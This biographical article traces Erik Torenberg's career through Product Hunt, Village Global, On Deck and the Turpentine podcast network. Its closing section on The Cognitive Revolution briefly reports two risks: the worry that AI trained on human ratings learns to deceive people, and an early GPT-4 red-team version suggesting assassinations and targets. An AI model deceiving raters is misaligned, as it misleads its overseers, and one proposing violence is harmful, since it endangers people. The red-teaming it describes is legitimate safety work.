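# Erik Torenberg's career: from Product Hunt and Village Global to Andreessen Horowitz

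## Product Hunt and Village Global: community work and a first venture fund, 2011 to 2023

Erik Torenberg is an American technology entrepreneur, investor and podcast host. Since April 2025 he has been a general partner at the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), where he invests and runs the marketing and ecosystem teams, according to a16z's *Erik Torenberg*. Before that, he was the first employee of Product Hunt, a website for discovering new products, and helped start the venture fund Village Global, the fellowship business On Deck and the podcast network Turpentine.

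### How venture capital works

A venture capital firm buys shares in young companies. Many of these companies fail, and the firm relies on a few large successes to cover the losses. Most of the money comes from limited partners, such as university endowments, pension funds and wealthy individuals, who commit a sum to a fund but do not manage it. The general partners run the fund. They find companies, decide which to back and advise them afterwards.

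A fund turns its shares into cash at an exit, usually when a larger company buys the startup or the startup lists on a stock exchange. This can take ten years. The limited partners get their money back first, and the general partners then keep part of the profit, often about a fifth, which investors call "carry". General partners also draw a yearly fee. Torenberg said in Software Engineering Daily's *Venture Capital with Erik Torenberg* (2020) that venture capitalists get rich from carry rather than salaries.

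Startups raise money in stages. A seed investment is one of the first and often comes before the company has any revenue. Larger rounds follow, called Series A, Series B and so on. Seed investors have few figures to study, so they judge mostly by the founders, and meeting those founders before other investors do helps a great deal.

### rapt.fm

Torenberg earned an economics degree at the University of Michigan, according to *Erik Torenberg*, a biography from Kauffman Fellows, which trains venture investors. He met Jamie Pitts at a Startup Weekend in Ann Arbor, a contest for new business ideas. Model D's *Rapt.fm transforms freestyle rap into an Internet start-up* reports that their plan for a freestyle rap website won the top award and that the two built a company on it in Detroit, with Torenberg as chief executive. Metro Times' *Battle Rap for the Masses* dates the company to 2012, while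 a first-person career profile, also titled *Erik Torenberg*, dates it from 2011 to 2013.

Rapt.fm showed two rappers on a split screen. Over three rounds, they took 45-second turns improvising to a random beat while other users watched, chatted and voted. For most of a summer of testing, the site opened only on Monday and Wednesday evenings. In Xconomy's *Detroit-based Rapt.fm Opens 24-hour Access; Inks Deals with Rappers*, Torenberg claimed 7,000 users that July, a crowd of 1,000 at one session and an average visit of 25 minutes.

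He later told Software Engineering Daily that the charitable explanation for the failure was that it was too early for live video, but he also admitted to poor execution in a first company. The main problem seems to have been lack of demand. The founders had told each other that anyone who can talk can freestyle, but most people didn't want to, and those who did had little money to spend.

### Product Hunt

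Ryan Hoover, then in charge of product at the games company PlayHaven, started Product Hunt in November 2013 as an email list. He invited a couple of dozen people he knew, many of them at startups, to contribute links to new products, and a few hundred readers soon subscribed, according to First Round Review's *Product Hunt is Everywhere*. Hoover (2014) recalled in *Making Product Hunt* that his friend Nathan Bashaw then designed and coded a website in five days around Thanksgiving.

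Members of Product Hunt posted links to new apps, websites and gadgets, each with a one-line description. Other members voted for the products they liked, and products moved up the page based on those votes. Each product had its own discussion, and nearly half of these discussions included the product's maker, according to Sinofsky's *Product Hunt* (2014). The list started afresh every morning, and the site archived the ten most popular products of each past day. At 7:30 a.m. Pacific time, subscribers received an email with the previous day's top five. Hoover wanted people to make Product Hunt a daily habit, and he judged the site by how many of them clicked through to the products.

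He also restricted commenting to people whom Hoover's team or existing members had invited, though outsiders could vote. Griffith (2014) observed in *Step one* that many of those invited were investors, journalists and well-known founders, who had reputations to protect and were less likely to be rude in public. She contrasted the result with Hacker News, an older discussion board for startups that had become notorious for sour comments. The drawback was that choosing members by hand took a lot of work.

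Torenberg did much of that work, collaborating with Hoover on community, marketing and business development. *The 7 (mostly free) tools Product Hunt used* (Torenberg, 2014) describes what this involved. Each day the team wrote to the makers of the ten leading products to congratulate them and ask how much traffic they had received. It greeted influential newcomers, looked up where the most active users lived and held happy hours there. It also answered hundreds of emails a day, some with stock replies. When the team first posted draft designs for comment, it got almost 250 responses, which improved the pages and gave respondents a reason to feel that the site was partly theirs. The team also held brunches for 20 to 25 guests, preferably strangers to one another, and charged them in advance because people who have paid tend to turn up.

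Accounts differ on when Torenberg joined Product Hunt. YesPress' profile, *Erik Torenberg, General Partner at Andreessen Horowitz*, gives 2013, while his own career profile gives 2014 to 2016. The later date is more likely, because Product Hunt did not exist before November 2013, and for the rest of that year it was a side project that Hoover ran with a friend's help.

By August 2014 the site had 250,000 visitors a month and 51,000 newsletter readers, Griffith reported, and it had just raised $1 million in seed money. It had hardly any income. The startup school Y Combinator had admitted the company that year, and the top comment on Hacker News had asked "How is Product Hunt even a business?" Hoover called this a valid criticism and talked of advertising and, later, of selling products through the site. In October, with the question still open, a16z led a Series A round of $6.1 million, and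 Steven Sinofsky joined the board on the firm's behalf.

a16z first got to know Torenberg through that investment, according to *Introducing Erik Torenberg* (Andreessen and Torenberg, 2025), the post that announced his appointment there more than ten years later. Marc Andreessen, its first author, co-founded the firm. AngelList, which connects startups with investors and recruits, later bought Product Hunt. *How to build a $20 million community like Product Hunt*, from the newsletter 5to9, puts the price at about $20 million. If that figure is right, the sale was modest for a company that had raised $7.1 million in 2014 alone, and the people Torenberg met there were worth more to him than the sale.

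While still at Product Hunt, he started On Deck, which began as a series of dinners for people thinking about their next job or company. In 2017 he co-founded Token Daily, a site about cryptocurrencies that later became Volt Capital, according to NFX's *Investing Profile*.

### Village Global: who started it and how it chose companies

In April 2017 TechCrunch reported that Torenberg and Ben Casnocha were preparing a venture fund, and Village Global opened that September (Tannam, 2017, *Village Global VC fund backed by major tech figureheads*). Torenberg, who "founded" the firm according to his a16z biography, was one of at least four founders. Casnocha had written two books with LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman and worked on special projects at LinkedIn and the venture firm Greylock, according to Village Global's *Ben Casnocha*. Anne Dwane, whom the Computer History Museum's *Anne Dwane* lists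 as a co-founder, had run Zinch, a network that connected students with colleges and scholarships. The fourth was Ross Fubini, whom ICR introduced on its podcast as a co-founder of Village Global and the founder of another firm, XYZ Ventures.

Torenberg's argument for the fund began with a criticism of venture capital. He told Software Engineering Daily that venture capitalists believe in markets but run their firms like central planners, with five people on Sand Hill Road, the Silicon Valley street where many firms have their offices, deciding on every industry, region and founder. He thought this had been workable when a single investor could follow the whole internet business, but that by 2020 the field had split into too many specialities for five people to know.

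Village Global therefore handed much of the choosing to outsiders, whom it called network leaders. They were founders and angel investors (people who invest their own money in startups) with knowledge of one industry, one city or the former staff of one successful company. A network leader might invest alongside the fund or receive a pool of the fund's money to place. The firm asked leaders to risk some money of their own, and it promised them part of the carry on the companies they worked on. To take invented figures, suppose that the fund puts $100,000 into a startup and eventually gets $1.1 million for its shares. The profit is $1 million, and carry at a fifth comes to $200,000. A leader with a right to a quarter of that would collect $50,000, on top of any gain from a personal investment. (Real funds usually work out carry across all their investments, so losses elsewhere would reduce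 the sum.)

The work had three parts: finding companies, deciding whether to invest in them, and helping them afterwards. Different leaders could do each part, and Torenberg called the few who did all three "unicorns". An expert in financial technology in poorer countries, for example, might decide whether to invest in a company in that field. Torenberg also mentioned a founder whose business automated compliance with US Food and Drug Administration rules, and to whom the firm would send startups that needed such advice.

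The arrangement was meant to solve a problem of scale. In an ordinary firm, each extra investment takes time from the same few partners, so they choose less well and give each company less help as the portfolio grows. In Torenberg's view, Y Combinator had avoided this by getting the founders in its programme to help one another, but it had 15 years of founders. Village Global had none, so it paid people to help instead. By January 2020 it had 180 companies, each with a network leader or a partner assigned to it, and Torenberg said that a leader chose two or three deals a year. This is plausible, since 180 companies in a little over two years is roughly 80 investments a year, which 27 to 40 active leaders could have picked at that rate, and Torenberg said there were "many dozens" of leaders.

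Sequoia, Accel and Founders Fund were among the firms that already used scouts, outsiders who bring in deals for a share of the profit. *Village Global raises $100M seed scout fund from Zuck, Bezos…*, a 2018 news story, warns that scouts may be too inexperienced to choose well and may neglect their own companies while they look for other people's. Another difficulty is that a leader with a small personal stake and a free share of the profits gains from a success but loses little from a failure, which could encourage risky bets. That may suit a seed fund, since its returns depend on rare large successes anyway. The news story also says scouts could give founders without the usual connections more people to approach than a few famous financiers.

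### The famous backers and the Network Catalyst

The list of limited partners drew the headlines. It included Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Bill Gates of Microsoft, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Hoffman. Village Global used them for more than money. Torenberg said that thousands of seed funds were competing for the same founders and that each needed a way to stand out. He contrasted his firm with a16z, which had become known for employing more than 100 people to provide services to its companies. Village Global had only a handful of employees and offered introductions. His podcast, Venture Stories, also helped the firm stand out and find new network leaders.

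Early news stories about Village Global mentioned mentorship from Bill Gates and the other backers. The firm's *Network* promises only meetings "when you're ready" and group sessions for the strongest companies in the portfolio. Some founders got more than that, including the head of VeriSIM Life, a company from the first fund, who reported a one-to-one meeting with Gates in a testimonial on Village Global's website. The backers also got an early look at companies in which they could invest directly. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that Bezos had joined the Series A round of Pave, which sells data on pay, in 2020, and that Schmidt had backed the fraud-prevention company Sardine in 2022. Dwane told Bloomberg that the famous names attracted good angel investors, who found good founders, who then gave the famous names something to invest in.

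In 2018 the firm added a 90-day programme, the Network Catalyst, for companies that wanted closer help with their product and their contacts. A startup that joined received $120,000 and gave up 7 percent of its shares. The price implies a value for the whole company:

$120,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ $1.71 million

This is the value after the investment, including the $120,000 in new cash. Without that cash, the business is valued at about $1.59 million. The calculation leaves out the programme, which the founder also received in exchange for the shares. A founder who thought the help was worth another $50,000 would in effect have sold 7 percent for $170,000, which implies a value of about $2.4 million. A founder who found the help useless would have sold the shares cheaply. The cost becomes apparent only if the company does well. If it later sold for $50 million without having issued any more shares, the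 7 percent would be worth $3.5 million.

### The three funds and their results

Village Global's first fund was $100 million. Its second was $125 million, and AUM13F's *Village Global Management LLC*, a digest of regulatory filings, dates the paperwork to March 2021. When Village Global announced that fund, it said it had backed more than 200 founding teams, which had since raised over $1.5 billion from investors. Village Global's *Insights* dates the third fund, of about $250 million, to 1 November 2023. According to Bloomberg, most of that money came from well-known individuals, and the endowments of Princeton and Vanderbilt also contributed, as did Sanabil, a Saudi state investment company. Hoffman became chairman of the firm, which then had 13 employees, some 300 startups in its portfolio and more than $500 million under management.

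These figures cover only money coming in. Bloomberg said little about returns, noting that the six-year-old firm had "yet to have many notable exits". Six years is early for a seed fund, and several of its companies, such as the lender Addi and the contract-software maker Evisort, had gone on to raise Series B or C rounds. Later rounds raise the value of the fund's shares but bring it no cash. AUM13F lists $831.9 million in total assets for March 2025, including $356.6 million under the first fund. If the listing is accurate, the early investments had gained a great deal on paper, but it does not show how much cash the limited partners had received. By late 2023 the firm had shown that it could attract backers and founders, but not yet that its outsiders chose investments better than a small team at a traditional venture firm.

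Torenberg was no longer in charge by then. "Ben, Anne, Erik" had signed the announcement of the second fund, but Dwane, Casnocha and Hoffman signed that of the third, *Village Global III*, and Bloomberg named Casnocha and Dwane as the firm's joint leaders. A podcast episode from October 2021, *Accelerating the next wave of global founders*, still introduced him as a partner beside those two, so his part in leading the firm seems to have ended between October 2021 and November 2023. He had become co-chief executive of On Deck at about the time of the episode, and he gave up that post a year later, according to *On Deck tried to do it all* (2022). The two jobs had overlapped for a while. A colleague at Village Global described him to Sacra as a full-time investor who was also incubating a company. An older Village Global team page lists him as a venture partner, a title that usually goes to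 someone who helps with deals and does not run the firm. The current page, *Team*, lists him as "Partner Emeritus".

### His own investments

Torenberg also invested personally, starting in 2014 according to his career profile. His a16z biography credits him with seed investments in Scale AI, which prepares labelled data for training AI models; Applied Intuition, which makes software for self-driving vehicles and other machines; Pave; Lattice, which makes personnel software; and Rappi, a Colombian delivery service. Scale AI and Applied Intuition are his first documented stakes in AI. NFX's *Erik Torenberg & James Currier on being Citizens of the Internet*, an interview page from when On Deck's fellowship was new, lists Scale AI among ten named investments and "~80 more". His career profile also lists Perplexity, an AI search company.

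These lists of his investments give neither the amounts he invested nor what he made. They also mix companies he backed at the start with ones he invested in when they were already large. Andreessen and Torenberg count Figma, Flexport and Replit among a16z's co-investments with him, and his own profile marks all three as "late". It is also not always clear whether an investment was his own or Village Global's. Pave is on his personal list at a16z, but Bloomberg treats it as a Village Global company. The career profile lists VeriSIM Life among his angel investments, although the company belongs to Village Global's first fund.

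In January 2020 Torenberg told Software Engineering Daily that his reading about where the world was heading had led him to spend more time on homeschooling, mental health, education and the future of labour. He was also keen on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Nothing suggests that he had a particular plan for AI in these years. To find founders, he built things they would want to use, such as a way to find a co-founder or a customer, so that he could meet them before other investors did. He reasoned that he could not hope to judge a ride-sharing company better than Bill Gurley, a celebrated investor at the venture firm Benchmark. He said he had started On Deck as part of this approach to meeting founders early.

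## On Deck: a fellowship business grows and contracts, 2016 to 2023

Torenberg launched On Deck as a series of dinners in San Francisco in May 2016, according to The Big Bet's *Why On Deck Reinvented the Program that Launched $10 Billion in Startups*, an interview with the co-founder Julian Weisser. The dinners were for people who had left a job, or were about to, and did not yet know what to do next. Torenberg took the name from baseball, where the player "on deck" is the next to bat. Many guests had not told their employers they were thinking of leaving, so everyone had to keep the others' names secret. The only other rule was to help people without expecting anything in return.

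Volunteers took the dinners to other cities. In a memorandum for investors, On Deck (2021) counted more than 5,000 guests in 23 cities over the first three years, while The Big Bet gives more than 3,000 in 24. One of the volunteers was David Booth, a New Zealander who had been an early employee of AngelList. According to Blackbird (2024), a venture firm that later hired him, Booth opened a London office in 2017 for Carta, which makes software for tracking who owns a startup's shares. While there, he started On Deck's European dinners. By early 2021 Booth was On Deck's chief executive and Torenberg its chairman. Weisser worked on the founder fellowship from its first year and eventually took charge of it.

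### The founder fellowship

On Deck held several retreats for founders in early 2019, and that June it opened an eight-week fellowship in San Francisco. It was for experienced engineers, product managers and other startup staff who were in the earliest stages of starting a company. Applicants did not need to have succeeded with an earlier startup, but the head of operations, Brandon Taleisnik, said it "certainly helps". The memorandum puts the first group at 120 people, while *The On Deck Fellowship*, Booth's announcement of the second group that September, puts it at about 100.

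Fellows attended themed dinners, co-working days, workshops, hackathons and retreats. The main attraction was the other fellows. Hari Raghavan, a member of the first group, wrote under Booth's announcement that he had met several people who could have been his co-founders. Others said they had tested an idea or found friends who were also starting out. On Deck charged what Booth called a "small fee" and took no shares in the fellows' companies. A year later Marti (2020), a rejected applicant, put the price at $1,500 in *Applied to On Deck Fellowship*.

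The second fellowship began in October 2019 with about 120 people in San Francisco and 80 in New York. By the end of the year the two groups had formed almost 80 companies and raised over $23 million, according to The Big Bet. On Deck had picked people who were already close to starting a company, so its contribution to these results is hard to judge.

### The move online

A third group was about to start in San Francisco in March 2020 when the pandemic ended dinners and co-working days. On Deck considered a postponement, but some fellows had just quit their jobs, and Weisser argued that people ready to start a company can't wait six months. On Deck moved the programme online, and Weisser said that nobody cancelled. He shut down a separate product his team had been building and had the team build tools for On Deck, such as member directories, which had mattered less when fellows met in person.

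Most of the third group lived around San Francisco because they had expected to meet there, while the fourth group came from all over the world. By about autumn 2020, the fellowship lasted ten weeks and took 200 founders at a time.

On Deck then opened programmes for other kinds of work. Product Hunt's *On Deck* lists eight launches from 27 October 2020 to 12 January 2021. These were for people who built software without writing code, people who wanted to be among a startup's first 50 employees, venture capitalists, founders of growing companies, climate entrepreneurs, community builders, chiefs of staff and designers. There were also programmes for writers, podcasters and angel investors. By spring 2021, On Deck had 17 programmes.

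### "Stanford for the internet"

On Deck explained the reasoning for this growth in the February 2021 memorandum, under the slogan "Stanford for the internet". A university gives its students friends, contacts and a reputation as well as courses, but most people stop getting these at about 22. On Deck proposed to sell the same things to working adults, who would learn mostly from one another in groups of 100 to 200, with a private social network as their campus.

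Communities tend to get worse as they grow, which McCormick called "evaporative cooling" in *What's On Deck for On Deck?*, an essay that Torenberg republished in his Substack newsletter. On Deck tried to avoid this by adding programmes of moderate size instead of making the founder fellowship very large. It also tried to choose programmes whose members had something to offer the existing ones. Founders needed money and angel investors needed companies to back, so the founder fellowship and a programme for angels made each other more useful. Fees would pay for better staff and events, which would improve On Deck's reputation and attract more applicants.

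On Deck found many of the leaders for its new programmes among its own members, and nearly a third of its 56 staff had come from the community. Max Nussenbaum, for example, was in the founder fellowship with McCormick and later ran the writers' programme. Other leaders came from outside and brought an audience. Sar Haribhakti left a job in financial technology to start On Deck's programme in that field and promoted it to his Twitter followers.

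McCormick had been a fellow and was investing in the company, so he was not a neutral judge. He did name evaporative cooling, the end of the pandemic, and more specialised competitors as risks. He could have added that the links between programmes can also spread problems. If On Deck admitted weaker founders, the angels would have fewer good investments and might leave, which would make the fellowship less valuable to the next founders.

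The memorandum's growth plan made this a serious danger. On Deck hoped to run up to 120 groups of 100 to 200 people in 2021. Running all 120 would take 12,000 to 24,000 participants in one year, and On Deck had had about 2,500 since becoming a business.

### Revenue and the first large investment

On Deck reported revenue of $2.71 million for 2020 and a net profit of $763,000. It also said that it had entered 2021 at a run rate of about $20 million. A run rate is an estimate of a year's revenue from a short recent period:

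$20 million ÷ 12 ≈ $1.67 million a month

That is about 60 percent of what On Deck took in during all of 2020, so the estimate must rest on a few very good weeks or months. On Deck had just launched several programmes and charged for them upfront, often $2,000 to $5,000 or more per person. To keep up that pace, it had to keep finding new customers or sell more programmes to past ones. It had some success with repeat customers. A quarter of the first writers' group had already done the founder fellowship. On Deck also earned money from corporate partners and recruiting.

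Founders Fund, a Silicon Valley venture firm, led a $20 million Series A round that valued On Deck at $250 million, about 92 times its 2020 revenue. Keith Rabois, the partner responsible for the investment, said he and Torenberg had talked for years about building a "monopoly on talent".

Not Boring's *What's On Deck for On Deck?*, the original version of McCormick's essay, lists Village Global among the other investors. Torenberg was a partner at Village Global and chairman of On Deck, so he had an interest on both sides of the deal. A high price was good for On Deck's existing owners, including him, but bad for Village Global's limited partners. Founders Fund led the round, and the lead investor usually negotiates the price, which reduced the risk to the limited partners.

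The memorandum had said that On Deck was profitable and that "additional capital doesn't equal additional growth". A few months later, the company nonetheless raised a $40 million Series B round led by Tiger Global, a New York investment firm.

### ODX: from selling membership to investing

On 21 October 2021, On Deck announced ODX, an accelerator, or programme that invests in very young companies and helps them for a few months. Each company would receive $125,000 and an adviser to help it plan and navigate On Deck's network. In return, On Deck would take a 7 percent stake, the same as Village Global's Network Catalyst took for $120,000. The money was to come from a new fund of more than $100 million, to which On Deck invited its members to contribute.

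In *Announcing ODX*, Torenberg called ODX "what we've been building up to for the last 5 years". He argued that founders had lacked capital and credentials in the 1990s, and then engineering skills after cloud computing made startups cheap. By 2021, he wrote, the hard part was getting noticed and finding the right co-founder, first employees and first customers. In his account, On Deck already had a network and would add money, while ordinary venture firms started with money and tried to build a network around it. Members who had invested in the fund would also have a reason to help its companies.

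ODX changed how On Deck made money. Fellows paid before the programme began, but any income from shares would take years to arrive. On Deck also gave up income from its best-known product, announcing on its podcast, The Deep End, that the founder fellowship would now be free for those accepted. The fellowship would serve people still exploring ideas, and ODX would take those ready to start. Some people in the fellowship could get grants of up to $25,000 for living expenses.

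An accelerator also needs staff long before its investments pay off. ODX charged its companies no fees, so it would have to rely on the yearly fee that a fund pays its managers. A $100 million fund paying the customary 2 percent yields $2 million a year, which is little for a company that would soon employ nearly 300 people.

Condia's *16 African startups backed by ODX Accelerator* reports more than 7,500 applications and about 125 companies in the programme. Investing $125,000 in each company would require about $15.6 million.

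### The contraction

Tiger Global had committed $65 million to the ODX fund but later said it could invest only $10 million, according to Axios' *The trouble with startup accelerators* (2022). On Deck had already spent part of its Series B money on expanding the accelerator, expecting the fund to take over the cost soon. Kieran, On Deck's fifteenth employee, says in *What I Learned Working in a Hypergrowth Startup* that Tiger broke a signed term sheet (a document setting out an investment's main terms). On Deck did not criticise Tiger in public and told Axios that the firm was "a valued investor".

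In early May 2022 On Deck laid off a quarter of its staff, about 72 people, including some who worked on investing and operations. On 4 August it laid off more than a third of those who remained. International Business Times' *On Deck Cuts Staff Again Over 'Fractured' Focus During 2-Year Growth* (2022) reports that the company put the number at 73 full-time workers, while TechCrunch's sources put it at more than 100. Both figures may be right, since the higher one could include contractors and part-time workers. The company's figure is consistent with the size of the cut. If 72 people were a quarter of the staff, about 216 remained after May, and 73 is just over a third of that.

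On Deck said the same day that it would move its career services into a separate company and focus on founders. By early October it had also closed ODX. Torenberg stepped down as co-chief executive that autumn and became chairman again.

### What went wrong

Booth and Torenberg attributed the August layoffs to a "broad focus" during two years of very fast growth, which they said had "fractured" the company's attention and brand. Kieran largely agrees. He recalls that people at On Deck warned him about "shiny object syndrome", a weakness for new projects, when he interviewed. When ODX opened, almost every early employee wanted to work on it, and he moved there too. Newer colleagues took over admissions for the roughly 20 fellowships that brought in the revenue.

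This explanation leaves out the money. A person familiar with On Deck's operations told Axios, "The money in the end was what unraveled it all." The 2022 downturn in startup funding probably explains why Tiger withdrew most of its commitment, and many other technology companies were cutting jobs at the time. But On Deck had chosen to build an accelerator before it had the cash to pay for one, and Tiger's $10 million would not have covered even the first 125 companies.

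The fellowships missed their revenue targets partly because of the downturn, but Kieran puts much of the blame on admissions. Once On Deck tied employees' pay to revenue and to the size of each group, it began to accept weaker applicants. The founder fellowship produced notable companies less often, and the network's reputation suffered. In the other programmes, most applicants came through advertisements and sponsored newsletters rather than recommendations from earlier fellows. New staff then turned admissions into a sales process, with On Deck trying to persuade candidates who would previously have had to make the case for their own admission. Kieran had built the old admissions system and may overstate its importance, but McCormick had warned of the same decline.

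The company was therefore right that it had tried to do too much, but this alone did not have to lead to two rounds of layoffs. It was also spending far more than it earned, and the fellowships were weakening just when it needed their income to replace Tiger's money.

### The fellowship after 2022

The founder fellowship survived under the name ODF. Booth had moved from chief executive to chairman by late 2023, and Sacra's *The state of pre-seed in 2024* introduces Weisser as chief executive. Members had been asking to meet in person again, so Weisser replaced the long online course with a week in San Francisco, followed by online membership and occasional events.

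He also made admission strict. In an interview with Glasp in about early 2025, he said ODF accepted 2 or 3 percent of applicants. It looked for people who had left their jobs or would within about three months, and preferred those who did not yet have a co-founder. He thought a long career at a large technology company with no side projects was a particularly bad sign. His most common mistake was believing senior people who swore they were about to quit.

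In spring 2025 ODF said it had helped more than 1,000 companies get started, which had together raised nearly $3 billion, according to HackerNoon's *ODF Launches Solo Club and Solo Founders Program to Normalize Solo Founding*. As with the earlier totals, some of these companies would have existed anyway. The companies ODF counted include Pave, which both Torenberg and Village Global backed, so On Deck's members included founders of the kind he had hoped to meet early.

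Startup Intros' directory entry, *On Deck Founders Fellowship*, describes groups of 80 to 150 people, with the 27th group due to start in February 2026. Fellows pay what they can, with $1,000 suggested, and ODF takes no shares. The size and terms are close to those of the fellowship On Deck ran in 2019.

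## Podcasts and private group chats: Turpentine and The Cognitive Revolution, 2017 to 2025

Torenberg began podcasting at Product Hunt, where he and Hoover hosted Maker Stories, one-on-one interviews about people's careers and lives. Product Hunt recorded more than 100 podcast episodes in its early years, with guests ranging from investors to the rapper G-Eazy. It stopped podcasting in 2016 to focus on its community, according to Product Hunt (2018).

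Torenberg returned to podcasting at Village Global with Venture Stories. The first episode, a conversation with Hoover and David Spinks about running communities, came out on 11 December 2017. Each episode covered one field, and Product Hunt's *Village Global* lists early ones on digital currencies, healthcare and the music industry. Torenberg told Software Engineering Daily that he wanted to build a catalogue with the best episode available on each sector, so that every kind of founder would find something relevant.

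The podcast also brought Village Global some business. In 2017, Torenberg announced Jared Seehafer as one of the guests, to discuss the Food and Drug Administration. Seehafer is probably the compliance expert Village Global was sending startups to by 2020. In Village Global's *Live Episode*, founders from the Network Catalyst explained what they found unusual about the programme, and listeners could find out where to apply in the episode notes.

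By January 2020 Torenberg also wanted to defend the technology industry. He said technologists had paid too little attention to politics and economics to understand why people had turned against them. Journalists had loved Product Hunt in 2014, but he doubted it could be as popular in the more hostile climate of 2020. He said that "being pro-technology is being pro-civilization", but he also wanted to work out which criticisms had merit.

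### How Turpentine worked

Torenberg announced Turpentine, a network of podcasts and newsletters, in June 2023 after about six months of work. The name comes from a remark he attributed to Picasso, that art critics talk about form and meaning when they meet, while artists talk about where to buy cheap turpentine. Turpentine's hosts would be people who worked in the fields they discussed.

A host needed only a couple of hours a week and either an existing show or an idea for one. Turpentine handled production, marketing and ad sales. Torenberg's *Introducing Turpentine* argues that the people who know most about a business are usually too busy to write down what they know, and that interviewing them is the easiest way to get it. He wanted to own the leading show for every senior job, such as chief financial officer, and for every investment field, such as cybersecurity.

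Sponsors paid for access to these specialised audiences. As an invented example, suppose a software company pays $4,000 to sponsor an episode heard by 2,000 finance chiefs, and each new customer is worth $40,000 in profit. The company breaks even if ten such episodes bring in one customer. It would pay far less to reach 2,000 people chosen at random, because hardly any of them buy software for a finance department. Torenberg's favourite precedent was Industry Dive, which published trade news for fields such as utilities and human resources and sold for $500 million, according to TBPN Digest's *Erik Torenberg joins Andreessen Horowitz as GP to lead media strategy* (2025), a summary of an interview.

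Turpentine had no outside investors, so every show had to earn money. Torenberg's *Executive summary*, an undated plan for the company, says that four full-time employees produced and sold advertising for 21 shows. Two of his early colleagues had done similar work. Amelia Salyers had helped run a16z's editorial work and podcasts, and Natalie Toren had worked on communications and the writers' community at On Deck.

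Although the plan was to recruit busy experts, Torenberg hosted or co-hosted all four of the shows he named at the launch:

- Moment of Zen, a discussion show with three hosts
- The Cognitive Revolution, about AI
- Upstream, an interview show about ideas and politics
- Media Empires, about people who had built media companies

Upstream started in late March 2023 with Marc Andreessen as its first guest. In August Torenberg added Turpentine VC, on which he asked investors how they had built their firms. He also discussed business news and politics each week with the economics writer Noah Smith on Econ 102. Other hosts joined the network, but much of its early output depended on Torenberg's time and contacts.

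### Media as a source of information

Torenberg wanted Turpentine to provide information as well as advertising income. In the launch post he described a media company as "a cash-flow machine that's also a data acquisition asset". Someone who interviews a dozen founders in the same field learns which of them understand it best, whom they admire and whom they would like to hire. An investor can use that knowledge to choose companies, and a recruiter to find candidates. On Deck had already helped Torenberg as an investor in a similar way.

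This arrangement gives a host reasons to be kind to guests. An interviewer who might want to invest in a company is unlikely to embarrass its founder, and founders may talk more freely to someone they see as an ally. Torenberg openly called Turpentine "decisively pro-tech". He also told listeners when he had a financial interest in a sponsor. In a March 2023 advertisement for Omneky, which uses AI to generate adverts, he said he believed in the company so much that he had invested in it. One of his investments was therefore helping to pay for his podcast.

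### The founder network

A private membership group, the Turpentine Network, developed alongside the shows. The notes to Turpentine's episode *Harnessing the Power of Curated C-Suite Communities* invited listeners to apply to join "over 400 Founders and Execs". The network was selective but may have been free, since the notes listed no fee. Torenberg was also interested in paid groups. His guest on that episode, Greg Raiten, had co-founded The Suite, a community for senior executives that earned money from memberships and sponsors, and they discussed how well charging for membership worked.

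The network was an example of what the *Executive summary* called building "other products on top of our owned audiences". It had an advantage over On Deck's later programmes because Turpentine could recruit from its own listeners at almost no cost. In the April 2025 post announcing that a16z was buying Turpentine, Andreessen and Torenberg wrote that some founders backed by a16z had given the network "rave reviews". Praise in an acquisition announcement is weak evidence of how useful members in general found the network.

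### The Cognitive Revolution

The Cognitive Revolution, a weekly podcast about AI, started in February 2023, four months before Torenberg announced the network. His partner was Nathan Labenz, the founder of Waymark, whose software helps people make video adverts. Labenz had followed arguments about the dangers of AI since about 2007. When OpenAI's language models began to solve problems that had held Waymark back, he stepped down as chief executive to work on AI full time.

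Labenz thought of the name The Cognitive Revolution because he expected AI to change society as deeply as the agricultural and industrial revolutions had. He thought people would hand over mental work to machines as they had once handed over physical work. Torenberg modeled the show on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast that covered the latest developments, explained why they mattered and held debates. The two hosts told Insider that they wanted guests who were building AI, not "people analyzing from the sidelines".

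Their second episode of The Cognitive Revolution, *The Upside and Downside Case for AI*, came out on 10 February 2023 and shows how they divided the work at first. Torenberg asked short questions, and Labenz talked for most of the 80 minutes. Labenz predicted that existing methods would be enough to give people everywhere a cheap, competent AI doctor. He also took the risk of catastrophe seriously. He said developers were training AI systems to produce whatever answers people rated highly, and since people are easy to flatter and mislead, a system might learn that deceiving them earned better scores.

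The eleventh episode of The Cognitive Revolution, in late March, was *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*. Labenz had spent two months testing an early version of GPT-4, first as a customer and then on OpenAI's "red team", a group that looks for dangerous behaviour before a product's release. To measure its ability, he re-enacted past conversations with a doctor, a dentist and a lawyer, and found that its advice usually agreed with theirs. But the early version would also do almost anything he asked. When he said he wanted to slow down AI progress and needed something that would work quickly, it suggested assassinations and then named possible targets. Labenz found that the version OpenAI released refused violent requests, but he urged developers not to build a far larger model until they understood GPT-4 better.

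Labenz introduced that episode as "a bit different" because Torenberg was interviewing him. By then, Labenz seems to have normally interviewed the guests himself. Insider reported that he also did extensive research before each episode. The show's credits list Torenberg as an executive producer, and his company produced the show and looked for sponsors.

It is harder to say how often Torenberg hosted. Labenz's standard opening, "joined by my cohost, Erik Torenberg", doesn't show that Torenberg hosted an episode, because Labenz used it even for The Cognitive Revolution's *Understanding AI "Understanding" with Robert Wright of Nonzero Newsletter & Podcast*, in which Wright interviewed Labenz. Torenberg certainly hosted the two episodes described above, and he may have joined others in the first weeks. Pod Engine's *The Cognitive Revolution* counts 405 episodes since February 2023 and lists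 Labenz and Prakash Narayanan as the hosts, while the show's own website names only Labenz. Torenberg therefore co-founded and produced the podcast and sometimes hosted it, but Labenz did the great majority of the interviewing.

### What the programme covered

The show reached Apple's list of the 100 most popular technology podcasts after five episodes and had climbed to number 60 by late March 2023. Its audience included people who worked on AI safety. On 22 November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, the show released an interview in which Labenz described his time on the red team and his dealings with the board. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, later told its podcast listeners that the interview was one of the first things that had helped make sense of the dismissal.

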